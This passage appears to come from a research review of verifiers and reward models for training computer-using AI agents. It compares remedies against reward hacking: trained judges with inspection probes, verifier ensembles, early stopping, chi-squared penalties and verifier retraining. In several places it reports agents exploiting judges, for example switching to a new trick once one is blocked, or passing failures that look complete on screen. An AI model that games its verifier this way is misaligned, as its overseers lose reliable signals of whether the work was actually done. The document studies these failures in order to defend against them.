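| Judge | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) | WebArena-Verified (web) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted with examples | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, prompted | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| The same Qwen model, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |

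Without the probe, the trained judge's agreement on OSWorld fell to 74.1%. The gain on websites was small, and more than a third of the verdicts there still disagreed with the scripts.

Letting a verifier act doesn't guarantee better verdicts. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that VAGEN, the verifier introduced in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, used such inspections to raise accuracy on OSWorld-Verified from 84.7% to 92.9%. But when the VeriCUA researchers ran VAGEN with the small Qwen model, it matched the scripts on only 65.3% of OSWorld trajectories, compared with 71.5% for a verifier that used the same model but saw only screenshots.

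Training made inspection more efficient. The trained judge used 48–60% fewer probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with examples, although this comparison excludes the tokens the judges themselves used. Training the judge required 16 data-centre GPUs, eight to update it and eight to generate its attempts. The environment also has to remain available in its final state, which is easy on a virtual machine but may be impossible on a live website.

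*VeriCUA* also tests the verifier as the source of reward for training a computer-using agent. Before training, the agent solved 123 of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts. It solved 128 after training with the prompted judge and 132 with the trained judge. On the 74 tasks it had not practised, the number solved rose from 13 to 17 with the trained judge. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

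During this training, the judge matched the scripts 81.4% of the time and wrongly rejected only 4.6% of successes. Most of its errors were therefore failures that it accepted, and it must have accepted at least 18% of the attempts that the scripts counted as failures. It tried to use the probe in only 4.3% of cases. A longer training run could reward the agent for failures that look complete on the screen, because the judge would be unlikely to inspect them.

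### Using several verifiers

If verifiers make different mistakes, one may catch a failure that another misses. Researchers first tested this idea on reward models for text. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining several reward models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, over-optimisation did not occur with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but it did occur with the average when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely.

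Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models worked better if their members had been pretrained separately than if they differed only in fine-tuning. But even separately pretrained members shared some errors, and language models learned to exploit those errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the theoretical reason. As an ensemble grows, independent errors average out, but the trained policy converges on whatever bias the members share.

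Suppose each of three verifiers accepts 20% of failures. If their errors are independent, all three accept only 0.2³ = 0.8% of failures. Suppose instead that all three accept the same 10% of failures, and each independently accepts 11% of the rest. Each verifier still accepts about 20%, but requiring all three to agree lowers the rate only to about 10%. Adding more verifiers of the same kind hardly reduces it further, and training can make the shared errors more common.

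Language-model judges seem to be closer to the second case. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites 2026 studies that found correlated errors in panels of these judges and attributed them partly to similarities in training. For agents, the unanimous panel on *CUARewardBench* raised precision, but that test did not involve training against the panel.

Verifiers that look for different faults may be more useful than several that check for the same ones. *Fara-1.5* keeps a trajectory only if it passes three checks: whether the agent completed the task, whether it avoided needless steps, and whether it consulted the user before irreversible actions. On synthetic sites, the first check uses the list of database changes described earlier, which the developers found less noisy than the Universal Verifier. But they used these checks to filter data from other agents, so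 the results don't show whether an agent trained with reinforcement learning could learn to pass all three without doing the work.

### Limiting optimisation

A developer who can't remove a verifier's weaknesses can still stop training before the agent exploits them too heavily, but needs a separate measure of the true outcome to know when to stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends stopping if the reward rises while an independently measured win rate stalls for 200 steps, then returning to the last good version. It presents this as practical advice and gives no experiment to support the 200-step threshold.

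Early stopping keeps the best result so far, but it can't add the gains that a better verifier would have produced. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293, compared with 0.316 for the model trained with the strong one.

KL penalties have a similar limitation, since Gao and colleagues found no better results with them than with early stopping. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence between the original policy π₀ and the new policy π:

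χ² = average of [π(y) / π₀(y)]² over outputs y of the original policy, minus 1.

Because χ² divergence squares the ratio of new to old probabilities, it heavily penalises making a rare behaviour much more common. If training raises the frequency of an exploit from one in a million to one in a thousand and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats, but χ² is about 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the situations an agent reaches and what it does in them, rather than to its choice of action in each situation. A small change in one action can lead to a very different outcome, for example by changing whether the agent confirms a purchase.

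Their method starts from the correlation r between the learned score and the true reward under the original policy. If both gains are measured in standard deviations under that policy, then for positive r,

true gain ≥ [score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r.

The square root is the most that the part of the score unrelated to the true reward can contribute to the score gain. With χ² = 1, a score gain of 0.95 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.57 if r = 0.9 but only 0.17 if r = 0.5, so a less accurate score needs a stronger penalty.

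The correlation also depends on how often the agent succeeds. A verifier that accepts 80% of successes and 20% of failures has a correlation of 0.6 with the true outcome if the agent succeeds half the time, but only 0.31 if it succeeds 5% of the time. A developer who sets the penalty using a strong agent could therefore make it too weak for an agent that usually fails.

In several simulated environments known for reward hacking, penalising changes in the situations an agent reaches led to higher true rewards than penalising changes in its individual actions. Results also depended less on the penalty's strength with the chi-squared version than with a KL version. A separate neural network has to estimate the divergence, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes a more cautious method,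 which optimises the worst-case reward consistent with the measured correlation. Neither method has yet had a convincing test on agents that use real software and are judged by a learned verifier.

### Retraining the verifier

Error rates measured before training and repairs to the verifier can both become outdated as the agent changes. *No Free Checker* warns that a correction to a robot's verifier no longer holds after the next round of training.

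In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining of a reward model, using a small instruction-following language model as the policy. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and optimised the policy against a smaller reward model. In each of four rounds, they retrained the smaller reward model using responses from the latest policy.

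In the first round, the true score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the original. After four rounds, the true score was still positive at that distance, and the gap between the two reward models' scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round with every method the researchers used.

Training the reward model on data from all rounds worked better than using only the newest data. Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds gave no significant gain over using the latest one. Restarting each round from the original policy was safest. When the researchers continued from a policy that had already over-optimised, it did not recover, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A developer who finds an exploit should therefore probably return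 to an earlier version of the agent as well as repair the verifier.

Repairing a single weakness may only delay exploitation. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* repeated four runs with a fixed rule that rejected one of the tricks, and the model still exploited the judge in all four. In two of them, the rule blocked the trick that the model had exploited first in the original run. The model switched to another trick, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. The style check added to the ARE verifier seems to have lasted longer, perhaps because it applied to a whole class of strange messages.

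There is little evidence on how often developers need to retrain a verifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests doing so every 2,000 steps, again without an experiment to support it. That could be far too late, since Huang and colleagues' verifier failed after about 450 iterations and some of the planted tricks spread within 300 steps. It seems better to label a few of the agent's newest accepted trajectories at regular intervals and retrain when the verifier's errors become more common. Developers could use the same labels to correct the agent directly, as in the audits that Moya and colleagues propose.

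### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss tests | Failures that look like successes | Revealed that the *AgentSynth* verifier accepted 12% of them | Failures nobody thought of, and how often the agent produces each one |
| Automated search for exploits | Weaknesses the developer doesn't know about | More robust reward models for text | Exploits that the search misses |
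| Exact checks plus a language model | Wrong actions that sound plausible | Precision of 0.99, compared with 0.53 for a plain judge | Free text, which an agent exploited, and other valid solutions |
| Programs that read the application's state | Errors that barely show on the screen | Agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a judge | Visual requirements, and shortcuts to the right final state |
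| Inspection after the agent finishes | Facts missing from the screenshots | Agreement on OSWorld of 82.0%, compared with 74.1% without inspection | Failures that look complete, so the judge doesn't inspect them |
| Several verifiers | Mistakes that only one verifier makes | No over-optimisation in best-of-n with cautious ensembles | Mistakes that all the verifiers share |
| Early stopping or a KL penalty | Decline late in training | Preserves the gains made before the decline | The weaknesses themselves, and the need for an independent measure |
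| Chi-squared penalty | Rare exploits that become common | Higher true reward in simulated environments | Whether it works for agents that use real software |
| Repeated retraining | New failures that training produces | Less over-optimisation over four rounds | Some over-optimisation, and the cost of new labels |
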